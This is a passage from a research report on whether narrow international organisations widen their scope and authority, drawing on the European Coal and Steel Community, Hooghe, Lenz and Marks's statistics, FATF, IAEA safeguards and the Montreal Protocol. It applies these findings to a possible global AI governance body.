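Haas treated Monnet as proof of what a determined official could achieve. But Moravcsik says that Monnet was so hostile to the customs union in 1955 and 1956 that he begged Spaak, Beyen and Adenauer to abandon it. Loth credits Monnet with the idea of combining the two plans in April 1955, but also reports that in the autumn of 1956 he pressed Adenauer to finish the Euratom treaty first. On either account, the leading advocate of sectoral integration put his main hopes in Euratom rather than in the treaty that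 created the common market.

Liberal intergovernmentalism explains less convincingly why the common market took the form it did. Growing trade explains why many countries wanted lower tariffs, but not why these six chose a customs union with strong institutions. Erhard and much of West German industry preferred the wider, looser free-trade area that the British government endorsed in October 1956. Adenauer overruled Erhard, largely because he feared that the United States would withdraw troops and strike a deal with the Soviet Union without consulting Europe. Moravcsik accepts that such concerns mattered, especially in West Germany, but gives them less weight than commerce. These concerns seem to have been decisive in the autumn of 1956. But this doesn't support the case for spillover, because coal and steel caused neither the Suez crisis nor the American troop plans.

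### The neofunctionalist reply

Neofunctionalism became popular again after the Single European Act of 1986, when the European Community, which scholars had written off, was growing again. In that treaty, governments promised to complete a single market by the end of 1992 and agreed to pass many of the necessary laws by majority vote.

Sandholtz and Stone Sweet, in *Neo-functionalism and Supranational Governance*, argue that European integration never really stopped. Trade between members, court cases, Community legislation and the number of European lobbying groups all grew steadily through the 1960s and 1970s. In the same period, the European Court of Justice ruled that Community law overrode national law and that individuals could rely on it in national courts. The treaty did not expressly authorise either doctrine, and member governments had opposed both.

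Their version of spillover works through trade. Once tariffs fall, companies notice the next obstacle, such as a national product standard, and challenge it in court. If they win, governments come under pressure to agree on a common standard. A common standard makes trade easier and brings more companies into the market, where they run into further obstacles. In the *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979, a German importer challenged a rule that kept out a French liqueur because it contained too little alcohol. The Court sided with the importer, and the case helped establish the principle that goods lawfully sold in one member state should normally be allowed in the others.

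Statistical evidence supports this. Stone Sweet and Brunell found in 1998 that the legal system had increased trade between members, which in turn produced more litigation. Common rules also grew faster in sectors with more cross-border business, as the theory predicts. Moravcsik concedes that the Court is an exception to his account, and that the Commission under Jacques Delors decisively influenced parts of the single market programme. But he thinks neofunctionalists generalise too readily from these favourable cases.

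The reply is fairly strong for the period after 1958, but the cycle of trade and litigation began with a treaty that already covered trade in general. It also depended on a court that governments could hardly overrule, because changing the treaty required unanimity. The cycle is therefore good evidence that a broad agreement can deepen and spread further, but weak evidence that an agreement on one sector will become a broad one.

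### Which links have evidence behind them?

| Claimed link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Joint control of coal and steel created pressure to integrate energy and transport | The assembly's vote in 1954 and the High Authority's later energy proposals | Documented, but governments mostly resisted it |
| People from the Coal and Steel Community helped produce the Rome treaties | Negotiating records and memoirs | Documented |
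| The EEC borrowed the Community's institutional design | Both had an independent executive, a council of ministers, an assembly and a court | Very likely |
| Success in coal and steel made firms and governments want a common market | Trade in the two products grew before 1957 | Mostly inferred from the order of events |
| Without the Coal and Steel Community there would have been no common market | None that is direct | Inferred |

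The second link is the best evidence for spillover. Pierre Uri, the Coal and Steel Community's chief economist, co-wrote the experts' report on which the Rome treaties were based and drafted compromises when the negotiators got stuck. Spaak gave the High Authority's representatives a continuous advisory role on the steering committee, while other European organisations attended only when needed. In autumn 1956 Adenauer briefly agreed to let the Euratom treaty go first, which might have doomed the common market in France. According to Loth, Franz Etzel, the High Authority's vice-president, and the West German negotiator Walter Hallstein changed Adenauer's mind.

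The fourth link is much weaker. *Orchestrating Europe* reports that trade in coal and steel between the six member countries rose by 171% from 1952 to 1957, while production rose by only 43%. Yet in 1955 the French government still expected nearly all French businesses and unions to oppose a common market, which suggests that this success had not won them over.

Without the Coal and Steel Community, the Dutch would still have wanted a customs union, and manufacturers would still have wanted foreign customers. Western Europe might well have ended up with something closer to the British plan, with more members and weaker institutions. The Community's main contribution was probably to give the six governments experienced negotiators and a model for common institutions. That meets the causal condition for spillover, since without the Community a common market would probably have come later or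 in a weaker form. But the functional pressure from coal and steel was to integrate energy and transport, and the governments chose a common market instead.

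## How often do narrow international organisations broaden?

In *A Theory of International Organization*, Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) tracked 76 international organisations from 1950 to 2010 and recorded which of 25 policy areas, such as trade, health and migration, each one handled in each year. Organisations with a fixed task added only about one policy area, on average, between their founding and 2010. This large sample is a better guide to how often organisations broaden than the European Community, which is the most famous example of one that did.

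### Fixed tasks and open-ended contracts

Hooghe and colleagues call an organisation task-specific if its founding contract spells out the problem it will deal with. For example, the International Whaling Commission regulates whaling, and the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine deals with shipping on one river. A general-purpose organisation has an open-ended contract, which sets broad goals and leaves the members to work out later what those goals require. The European Union's treaties, for example, set the goal of "an ever closer union", and one article lets the governments act unanimously where a treaty goal needs powers that the treaties don't provide.

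(General-purpose organisations have nothing to do with general-purpose AI models. A task-specific organisation could oversee general-purpose models, and a general-purpose organisation could ignore AI.)

The two kinds of contract are also called complete and incomplete. No contract covers every contingency, so the difference is one of degree. Hooghe and colleagues still put each organisation in one group or the other, by searching its founding documents for a list of words.

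Governments need a good deal of trust to leave a contract open, because they are promising to cooperate on problems not yet identified. Hooghe and colleagues think this is easier among countries that have a lot in common. They call this commonality "community" and measure it by religion, culture, geography, political regime and legal tradition. Countries with little in common can still cooperate if they write down exactly what they are agreeing to. General-purpose organisations therefore tend to be small groups of similar countries, while task-specific ones can admit almost any country.

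| | Task-specific | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations in the sample (2010 or last year) | 44 | 32 |
| Median number of member states | 110 | 10 |
| New members per year | 1.3 | 0.31 |
| New policy areas per year | 0.022 | 0.185 |
| New policy areas, founding to 2010 | about 1 | 6.2 |

At these rates, a task-specific organisation adds a policy area about every 45 years, and a general-purpose organisation adds one every five or six years. Task-specific organisations grow mostly by admitting more countries.

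These averages don't show how many task-specific organisations widened. Perhaps nearly all added one area, or most added none and a few added several. But if 44 organisations added about 44 areas between them, and none shrank, at most four could have added ten or more. So growth from a single task to something like a general remit must be rare, as Schmitter expected when he called encapsulation the most likely outcome.

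The true rate for narrow organisations may be even lower, because the sample consists of relatively prominent organisations and leaves out most of the small technical bodies that Schmitter had in mind.

### What predicts growth?

The statistical models are in Hooghe, Lenz and Marks's *Online appendix for "A Theory of International Organization"* (2019). They use 3,203 observations, each covering one organisation in one year. The main models compare each organisation with itself at other times and control for how numerous, democratic, rich and unequal its members are. The table shows how many more policy areas the model predicts when one characteristic rises from the 5th to the 95th percentile and everything else stays the same.

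| Characteristic | Additional policy areas |
|---|---|
| Open-ended contract | 7.65 |
| Mandate to deal with trade | 2.31 |
| Community among members | 2.21 |

The first figure does not separate the effect of an open-ended contract from that of age. Hooghe and colleagues multiply each of these measures by the organisation's age, because they expect an open-ended contract to matter more the longer it has been running. The contract scale therefore runs from young, narrow organisations to old, open-ended ones.

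The difference is smaller between organisations of the same age. The contract scale runs from 1 to 122, which suggests that it scores a complete (task-specific) contract as 1 and an open-ended one as 2, then multiplies the score by the organisation's age, up to 61 years. If so, the model's coefficient of 0.093 implies that after 40 years an open-ended organisation would handle about 3.7 more policy areas than a task-specific one (0.093 × 40). That is still a big difference, but about half of 7.65.

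The result is fairly robust. It holds when the authors drop organisations one at a time. When they use a model designed for counts, the contract measure is no longer statistically significant once they include community, which isn't very surprising, since the two measures are closely related. The effect of a trade mandate is weaker still, and it disappears once the model accounts for how many areas the organisation handled the year before.

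It is harder to tell whether an open-ended contract causes cooperation to broaden, because governments that already expect to cooperate on many subjects will write one. Hooghe and colleagues accept this, and say it makes little sense to treat the contract as simply coming first and causing the range of policies. The contract may mostly reflect what the members already wanted. Rivals that copied the European Union's wording would probably not see their own organisation grow as the EU has.

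Hooghe and colleagues also tested a version of functional spillover. If trade creates pressure to govern connected subjects, as Sandholtz and Stone Sweet argue happened in Europe, organisations should widen their scope as their members trade more with each other. The test used data from 1970 onwards on 34 organisations with a trade mandate, and three measures of trade interdependence. Two of the measures predicted wider scope on their own, but not once the models included other explanations. Interdependence did little to explain growth in authority either.

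So the European cycle of trade, lawsuits and new rules does not seem to be a general pattern. But trade is only one way policy areas can be connected, and we can infer little from these results about whether the links between, for example, AI-assisted hacking and AI-assisted biology would be strong enough to widen an agreement.

Of these 34 organisations, the European Union broadened most steeply, going from 4 policy areas to 24 while its membership rose from 6 to 28. Organisations that gained members also seemed to gain policy areas, but without the EU this pattern disappeared, while the effect of an open-ended contract remained. Early neofunctionalists thus built their theory on what turned out to be an outlier, though they could hardly have known this in 1958.

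### Does authority grow with scope?

Hooghe and colleagues measure authority in two ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Delegation is the power governments hand to an independent body, such as a secretariat or a court. Pooling is the power governments exercise jointly, for example by majority vote, so that a single government can be outvoted.

Delegation and pooling both tend to rise with scope. Each extra policy area is associated with about 0.015 more delegation and 0.010 more pooling, so an organisation has to broaden a lot before it gains much authority. One that added 20 areas, as the EU did, would be expected to gain about 0.3 on the delegation scale, while a typical task-specific organisation that added one would gain almost nothing. This mildly supports the spillover view, because it suggests that broadening is not always spill-around, where scope grows without authority.

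Organisations that attracted public political controversy, by contrast, tended to lose delegation and pooling, or gain less of them, as Hooghe and Marks's earlier theory of "constraining dissensus" predicted. Relying on experts may help an organisation avoid controversy. Fifteen of the 76 organisations require national representatives to have relevant professional qualifications, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for its air navigation commission, and these fifteen attracted roughly a third or a quarter as much controversy as the others. When controversy did arise, however, it reduced their authority about as much as it reduced that of the others.

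An organisation's subject also matters, because governments guard what the authors call core state powers, which include armed force, policing, borders and taxation. Task-specific organisations whose main job involves one of these powers score about 0.13 lower on pooling than those that deal with something like trade or transport. The authors call their conclusions on this point provisional because they lack good data on the underlying problems. Still, the result fits Haas's view that cooperation is harder when the task can't be separated from national power. An AI organisation might belong in either group, depending on whether its members treat frontier models as commercial products or as military assets.

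Even where authority grows, it may not go to a single office. Jetschke and Standaert, in *When international organisations grow, power spreads*, studied the treaties of 98 regional organisations from 1945 to 2016. They found that as organisations took on more work, formal powers spread across more organs, such as councils, courts and specialised agencies, although they had expected more centralisation. This might reassure a government that fears an all-powerful AI inspectorate, but treaties don't always show who holds power in practice.

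These studies don't settle whether weak agreements become demanding ones. Scholars known as transformationalists think they can. They recommend that governments start with an undemanding agreement that many countries will join, and they expect that working together will gradually change what those governments want. Downs is more doubtful. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, he argues that deeper cooperation generally goes with stronger enforcement, where depth is roughly how far an agreement requires governments to depart from what they would have done anyway. In 2000 Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom examined the transformational approach directly and remained sceptical.

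Even if demanding agreements tend to have stronger enforcement, this doesn't show how any one of them changed over time. Governments might accept demanding commitments because they can enforce them, or they might add enforcement because they have already decided on demanding commitments. Either way, an agreement is unlikely to become demanding without enforcement.

### Following the most powerful member

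Formal mandates can leave out much of what an organisation does. The mandates of the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, have barely changed in subject for decades, but their staff constantly move on to new problems.

Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, measures organisations' scope using 630,500 job postings from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024. Liu sorted about 3,100 postings by subject by hand, then trained a language model to sort the rest. If 18% of an organisation's advertised work concerns transport, transport counts as 18% of its focus.

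Liu then uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group after an event with the change in another group that the event should hardly have affected. For AI, the event is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The comparison group is 24 organisations whose work has little to do with AI, such as an African bureau for livestock. Liu divides the remaining organisations by whether their most powerful member, which Liu takes to be the one with the largest economy, had started to give AI more priority in its speeches to the UN General Assembly.

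Liu repeats the exercise for climate change, using the 2015 negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement and then Donald Trump's election in November 2016.

| Event | Organisations | Change in focus |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT released | Most powerful member gave AI more priority | Up 23.7 percentage points (AI and telecommunications combined) |
| ChatGPT released | Most powerful member did not | No significant change |
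| Paris negotiations | Most powerful member gave climate more priority | Up about 27.5 points (climate) |
| Paris negotiations | Most powerful member did not | No significant change |
| Trump elected | Development organisations with the United States as largest economy | Down about 26 points (climate) |
| Trump elected | All organisations with the United States as largest economy | Down 8.6 points (climate), not significant |

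Liu concludes that organisations take up a new issue only when their most powerful member cares about it, and drop it when that member loses interest. The evidence for dropping an issue comes entirely from climate change and is strong only for development organisations. Nobody has yet shown the same thing for AI.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the AI result as well:

- **Most of the increase is probably not AI.** Liu combines AI with telecommunications because so few postings were about AI. In the data as a whole, AI alone accounted for well under 1% of advertised work, even at its peak.

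- **The organisations that expanded are nearly all European.** Most of the 48 in this group belong to the EU or work closely with it. The EU was negotiating and then adopting its AI Act during the same period, so its agencies may have been preparing for a new law. Liu gets the same result after removing the European Commission, but the other agencies would still have had to prepare. The UN, the WHO and the International Atomic Energy Agency are all in the group with no significant change.

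- **Liu made a judgement call about the United States and China.** Both mentioned AI in their speeches. Liu nevertheless codes them as not prioritising its global governance, on the grounds that Washington preferred decentralised regulation and Beijing would accept governance only through the UN. This is defensible, but the United States is the largest economy in many global organisations, so the choice helps determine which of them end up in which group.

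- **The largest economy isn't always in charge.** Liu describes Japan as having shaped the Asian Development Bank's policies, yet the rule based on economic size puts the bank among the American-led organisations.

The climate results have a further weakness, which is that the comparison group for the Paris negotiations contains only four organisations.

Liu's account of how organisations expand is more persuasive. If governments were directing the expansion, one would expect them to fund a new subject before organisations hired staff for it. But in 90 organisations, funding that donors reserved for climate work did not predict more climate hiring over the next three years. In interviews, 14 current and former staff described senior officials looking for subjects that would keep their organisation relevant. One former official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said that its mandate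 had stayed the same but the interpretation of it kept changing.

This resembles cultivated spillover, except that the staff seem to be following a powerful government more than leading reluctant ones. They can also go further than that government wants. In 2023 an American Treasury official said the IMF should not be expert on climate issues, even though the Biden administration supported international cooperation on climate.

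Hiring AI specialists lets an organisation say more about AI, but doesn't give it the power to inspect a developer or block a model. Under the three-part test, Liu has found growth in scope but not in authority.

### A shock that hit everyone

The COVID-19 pandemic helps avoid part of the common-cause problem, because almost every organisation faced the same shock at once in the spring of 2020.

Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, looked at how 75 organisations responded between March and June 2020, based on what their websites reported:

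- 18 (24%) took on new tasks or created new policy instruments.
- 35 (47%) kept to their existing tasks and instruments.
- 22 (29%) did nothing or merely issued statements.

Fewer than 24% of the organisations widened in scope. The IMF, for example, is counted among the 18 because it created new ways to lend, but it stayed within finance and trade. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe is a better example of widening, since it began to provide humanitarian aid.

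Organisations were significantly more likely to expand if they were general-purpose rather than task-specific, or if they had more staff. Larger secretariats could reassign people to the crisis and often already had the relevant expertise. An organisation with ten times as many staff was about 1.6 times as likely to respond at all.

Organisations working in badly affected fields, such as health, trade or borders, were not significantly more likely to expand than others. The World Trade Organization did little beyond reporting on trade flows and issuing a joint statement with the IMF, although the pandemic had severely disrupted trade. This fits poorly with functional spillover, which would predict the most growth where existing tools were most obviously inadequate. Perhaps four months was too short for pressure to expand to build.

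Debre and Dijkstra also expected organisations that included both the United States and China to respond less ambitiously, but found no significant effect. This is modestly good news for AI cooperation. However, they call shared membership a crude measure of rivalry, and suggest that governments may have had little chance to block anything because many governing bodies weren't meeting. Secretariats can probably do more in an emergency than governments would normally let them do, particularly if the work is uncontroversial, but inspecting the world's most valuable technology companies would be controversial.

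### What this predicts for a global AI body

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries set up an organisation whose contract limited it to one task, such as collecting reports of serious AI incidents. Its many members would have little in common. If it grew at the average rate for task-specific organisations, it would add less than half a policy area in 20 years (0.022 a year × 20 years = 0.44).

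Its authority would probably grow slowly too. Governments that saw its work as national security would be reluctant to accept majority votes, and the results on core state powers suggest that this reluctance would last. The members would also lack several conditions neofunctionalists consider important, including democratic politics on both sides. Across the 76 organisations, those with more democratic members generally widened more, although the effect was modest.

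Liu's results suggest that the staff would still widen their activities if a powerful member approved. They might publish research on AI and jobs, or train officials in poorer countries. Liu's theory assumes a single most powerful member, so it is less clear what would happen if Washington and Beijing disagreed. The staff might stick to subjects that neither government objected to, which would exclude most of the difficult questions about frontier AI.

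The United Nations shows that a global organisation can have an open-ended contract, although Hooghe and colleagues' model predicts only about a 13% chance of the UN having one, given its diverse membership. But the UN's founders had just fought a world war on the same side, and it has far less authority over its members than the EU has over its own.

The main reason to doubt these predictions is that none of the studies measured quite the right thing. Hooghe and colleagues' list of 25 policy areas does not include AI. If an organisation began by testing whether models could help someone make a pathogen, and ended up licensing every frontier model, that would be an enormous expansion, but it might not add any policy areas on their scale. An organisation that added AI in farming and AI in schools to its remit might gain two areas while getting no closer to controlling frontier AI.

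The low average is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it could be too low for AI if the technical links between AI risks are unusually close. An organisation that tests a model for biological risks already has access to the model, staff who can run the tests and a relationship with the developer. Testing the same model for hacking ability would be a much smaller step than expanding from coal to transport. But governments would have to allow that step, and the statistics give little reason to expect that they would.

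## Which narrow global regimes widened, and what drove them?

The statistics describe the typical organisation, but a few narrow regimes have grown far more than average. The best known deal with money laundering, nuclear material and the ozone layer. We can't infer from these cases how often regimes grow, but their histories are detailed enough to show what triggered each expansion.

### From drug money to crypto-assets

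In July 1989 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to stop drug traffickers from moving their profits through banks. It was a temporary body with 16 members. Within about a year it agreed on 40 recommendations against money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate income. FATF's official history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), describes most of what followed.

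The first expansion came in 1996, when FATF extended its rules from drug money to the proceeds of all serious crimes, according to *FATF*, a page from CTIF-CFI, Belgium's financial intelligence unit. No obvious shock preceded it, and the most likely reason is functional. A bank clerk who sees a suspicious deposit usually can't tell whether the money came from cocaine or fraud. That same year, FATF also required banks to report suspicious transactions, a rule that would have made little sense for drug money alone.

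The second expansion followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. In early October, the G7 finance ministers welcomed FATF's decision to hold a special meeting to expand its mandate (statement at the G7 Information Centre). The U.S. Treasury told the delegates that FATF was "uniquely positioned" to combat terrorist financing. On 30 October, seven weeks after the attacks, the delegates agreed on eight new recommendations.

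The functional link between money laundering and terrorist financing was weaker. Money launderers disguise the proceeds of crime, whereas terrorists often use legally obtained money to commit one. Terrorist financing also involves much smaller sums. The September 11 attacks cost an estimated $500,000 to plan, while the United Nations put the proceeds of drug trafficking at $300 billion in 1987. FATF's tools were useful, but governments chose FATF mainly because it already existed and the United States wanted quick action. *The Merging of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism* (Zagaris, 2004) describes how American law combined the two subjects in much the same way after the attacks.

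In 2012 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) extended its standards to the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, mainly because of Iran and North Korea. Its own research had identified the problem and led first to guidance, then to standards worded as if binding. FATF followed the same path with crypto-assets, from a research report in 2014 to new standards in 2018. The practical case for widening the rules was strong, since criminals could avoid the banking rules by using businesses that those rules didn't cover. FATF (2026) reported in July that 83% of the jurisdictions it surveyed had passed laws requiring crypto companies to send customer information with transfers, up from 73% in 2025, though many had yet to put the rules into practice.

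### Why FATF could reuse its methods

FATF checks its members through peer review. In 1991 France, Sweden and the United Kingdom volunteered to go first, and experts from other member countries examined their laws and institutions. Examiners now rate a country on each of the 40 recommendations and on 11 measures of how well its system works. A country that does badly enough, for example by falling well short on 20 or more recommendations, may go to a second group for closer review. If its government doesn't fix the problems, FATF can put the country on a public list.

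None of these steps depends on the money coming from drugs. FATF can add a subject to its recommendations, and the same kinds of experts can cover it on their next visit. In October 2001, FATF gave members until the end of the year to assess themselves against the new terrorism rules and until June 2002 to comply, and warned of counter-measures against those that didn't (FATF, 2001). A new organisation would have needed years to build a comparable system. This is good evidence for the causal condition in the three-part test, even though the attacks were the immediate trigger.

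Scholars disagree about why countries respond to FATF's lists. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors pull back from listed countries. A UCLA summary of Morse's later book adds that banks inside those countries then lobby for new laws to win the business back. But Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, report statistical results that cast doubt on this explanation. Banks can consult many competing lists and buy detailed information about individual clients, so they may learn little from FATF's lists. Governments may still pass laws because they expect to suffer if they don't.

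OXIO's *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)*, a legal commentary, describes FATF as a temporary body with a non-binding mandate. Ministers removed the mandate's expiry date only in 2019. FATF says 44 of the 69 countries it had publicly listed by February 2019 had made the necessary reforms and left the process. This suggests that FATF has more influence than its legal status implies, though it doesn't prove that listing caused the reforms.

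FATF's remit also widened while its membership became more varied. Russia joined in 2003 and China in 2007, so both were members when it adopted the standards on weapons financing and crypto-assets. Its work has continued despite Russia's suspension, which was still in force in June (FATF, 2026). But the member governments all wanted to catch at least some of the same criminals, and the rules mostly burdened banks. FATF now covers more crimes, but always by tracking the money involved, and it still has no general authority over finance.

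### From one reactor to undeclared nuclear activity

Nuclear governance began with a comprehensive proposal. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, starting with uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet government wanted a ban on the bombs first and refused to give up its veto over punishments. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet government saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

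After the plan failed, governments started much smaller. Countries that exported reactors and uranium made buyers promise to use them peacefully, and some sent inspectors to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, gradually took over this work through its safeguards, the accounts and inspections that check that nuclear material isn't diverted to weapons. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, trace the first use of these safeguards to one Japanese research reactor in 1959. The reactor ran on Canadian uranium.

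The IAEA's first standard rules, from 1961, covered only reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts. The agency added larger reactors in 1965, plants that separate plutonium from used fuel in 1966, and fuel factories in 1968. These expansions were functional, because safeguarded material was moving into new kinds of plant and inspectors had to follow it. But a country could still legally keep other reactors and material outside the system.

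The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, closed this gap by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all material in their peaceful nuclear activities, including any they had produced themselves. The committee that drafted the model safeguards agreement included nearly 50 countries and met 82 times.

The United States and the Soviet Union did most to bring this about. In August 1967 they put forward identical drafts of the treaty, leaving the safeguards article blank because they had not yet agreed on it. According to the same study in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping the bomb from everyone else.

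The earlier safeguards helped too. Carlson and colleagues say that a decade of inspections had given governments confidence in the system, which some had doubted could work. The NPT assigned the new task to the IAEA, and the drafters of the model agreement reused several of its definitions and procedures. Without that experience, the superpowers might still have agreed on a treaty, but probably later or with weaker verification.

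### Why the accounts missed Iraq

Under the NPT system, inspectors mainly checked each country's accounts. For each area of a plant, they calculated

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Measurement error might explain the difference, which is well below the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as potentially enough for one bomb.

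This method can catch a government that takes material from a declared plant, but not one that builds a separate plant and never reports it, because the secret material doesn't enter the equation. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a hidden weapons programme while a member of the NPT.

In 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* argues that the original agreements had always given the IAEA authority over undeclared material, so this change was partly a decision to use existing powers. North Korea refused such an inspection in 1993, which showed that the power had little effect when a government wouldn't cooperate.

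Other measures needed new legal authority. The Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997, is voluntary, but countries that accept it must report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places. The board had approved protocols with 46 countries by December 1999, according to the IAEA, and Carlson and colleagues counted 136 in force by 2020. But nine of the 63 countries with both nuclear facilities and NPT-type safeguards still had no protocol fully in force.

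Iraq was the main trigger for the growth in IAEA safeguards, and the agency's staff did much of the work that followed. Mayhew (2023) also finds that much of the growth was a reaction to events and that the staff began some of the steps. But in 2012 several governments objected that the staff had introduced a new country-wide method of planning inspections without the board's formal approval. After two years of argument, IAEA members agreed that the method must stay strictly within existing agreements.

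In Schmitter's terms, the Additional Protocol was mostly build-up, since the IAEA gained authority to pursue the same goal.

Safeguards never reached the arsenals of the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China). Each chooses which facilities to offer for inspection and can withdraw them. When money is short, the IAEA usually cuts these inspections first. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the United States and Russia limited their largest nuclear weapons through separate treaties with their own inspection arrangements. It also notes that the IAEA can't punish violations and has to refer them to the UN Security Council, where the same five countries have vetoes.

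Starting small achieved much more than the Baruch Plan did, but it took about 40 years and worked mostly for countries that had agreed not to build bombs. A similar path for frontier AI could produce thorough inspections everywhere except in the countries with the leading developers.

### From ozone research to climate-warming gases

The ozone layer shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. By 1985 governments still disagreed about how to limit CFCs, so in the Vienna Convention they agreed only to cooperate on research, monitoring and sharing information, and planned further talks on controls.

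These talks led to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of three halons, which are fire-fighting chemicals. This spillover was unusually deliberate, because the negotiators had left controls for a second agreement from the start.

American pressure probably did more than the Antarctic ozone hole to bring about the Montreal Protocol. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and its companies feared that tougher national rules would leave them at a disadvantage against European competitors. By 1986 the main American industry group supported international limits. British scientists had reported the ozone hole two months after the Vienna meeting, and it increased public concern. But its cause was still uncertain in 1987, and Richard Benedick, the chief American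 negotiator, later denied that it drove the treaty.

The companies' position changed further as substitutes became available. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had cut back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed the search as limits became more likely, and in March 1988, after new evidence of ozone loss, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty gave companies a reason to invest in substitutes, and those substitutes then made stricter limits easier for governments to accept.

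The treaty's designers made it easy to tighten. If scientists find that the limits on a listed chemical are too weak, governments can change them through an **adjustment**. They must first seek consensus but can fall back on a two-thirds vote, which since 1990 has also required majorities among both developing and industrial countries. Governments have always reached consensus. An adjustment binds every party, even one that votes against it, without new ratification. To add a new chemical, governments need an **amendment**, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

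The distinction between adjustments and amendments closely matches the one between authority and scope. Governments gave up their individual veto over how fast to phase out chemicals they had already agreed to control (adjustments), but kept control over adding new ones (amendments). Amendments in 1990 and 1992 still added several industrial solvents, a pesticide and the first generation of CFC substitutes. Adjustments turned the planned 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 1996 in industrial countries.

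Developing countries had little reason to join a treaty that made refrigerators more expensive. In 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of switching to safer chemicals. Its initial three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did. Industrial countries pay for the fund, but its governing committee has equal numbers of members from rich and poor countries. The treaty also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every UN member eventually joined.

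The last major expansion dealt with a problem the regime had helped create. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. One common HFC warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed using the ozone treaty to phase HFCs down. China and India objected that HFCs belonged in the UN climate talks. The deadlock eased after Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in June 2013 to work together on HFCs, and governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016. By then American chemical companies were selling newer substitutes and supported the amendment.

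In their 2022 scientific assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme estimated that the Kigali Amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The estimate depends on what HFC emissions would have been without the amendment, and some national rules would probably have limited them anyway. Still, few other environmental agreements have a comparable effect.

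The Kigali Amendment is perhaps the clearest case of functional spillover among global agreements. Governments couldn't responsibly keep replacing CFCs while ignoring the effects of the replacements. Using an ozone treaty to protect the climate took them into a new policy area, but the same companies made the new chemicals for the same equipment, and the same officials and fund could manage the transition.

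Human emissions of nitrous oxide now do more damage to the ozone layer than those of any other single gas. The Montreal Protocol doesn't limit them, because most come from farming, and farmers have no simple substitute for nitrogen fertiliser. Governments instead extended the treaty to HFCs, which came from an industry they knew how to regulate, and left out a gas that fits the treaty's original purpose better but would have been much harder to control.

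### Did civil aviation start small?

Civil aviation, one of the three precedents in the GCSP article on starting with a few practical risks, is a poor example of a narrow regime that widened, because its rules were broad from the start. Governments signed a first general convention on flying in 1919. In 1944, representatives of 52 countries wrote the Chicago Convention, which covered airspace, navigation, aircraft registration, accident investigation and much else, and provided for a permanent organisation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

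ICAO later widened its scope. It added standards on aircraft noise in 1971 and on security in 1974, after a wave of hijackings. It began regular audits of national safety oversight in the late 1990s, and in 2016 its members agreed on a scheme to offset airlines' carbon emissions. Functional need explains the noise rules fairly well, since an airliner has to meet the standards of every country where it lands. The shock of the hijackings explains the security rules better than functional need does.

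But two of the original gaps remain. Governments couldn't agree in 1944 on a common system for routes and fares, and they still settle most of these matters in separate agreements. The convention also still excludes military aircraft. ICAO's history shows that a broad technical agreement can add related subjects, but not that a narrow agreement can become broad.

### What did the work?

The table gives a judgement about each major expansion. Several drivers were usually present, so the main one is sometimes debatable.

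| Expansion | Main driver | What else helped | Distance from the old scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug money to all serious crime, 1996 | Functional need | Existing bank checks | Small |
| Terrorist financing, 2001 | Shock | American sponsorship, reusable reviews and lists | Different problem, same tools |
| Weapons financing, 2012 | Powerful sponsors | FATF's own research | Different problem, same tools |
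| Crypto-assets, 2018 | Functional need | FATF's own research | Small |
| Safeguards on all declared peaceful material, 1970 | Powerful sponsors | Ten years of inspections | Same material, much wider coverage |
| Undeclared nuclear activity, 1997 | Shock | IAEA staff | Same goal, more authority |
| Limits on CFCs, 1987 | Powerful sponsor | Science, industry support | Planned in advance |
| Limits on HFCs, 2016 | Functional need | US-China agreement, substitutes, the fund | Different harm, same industry |

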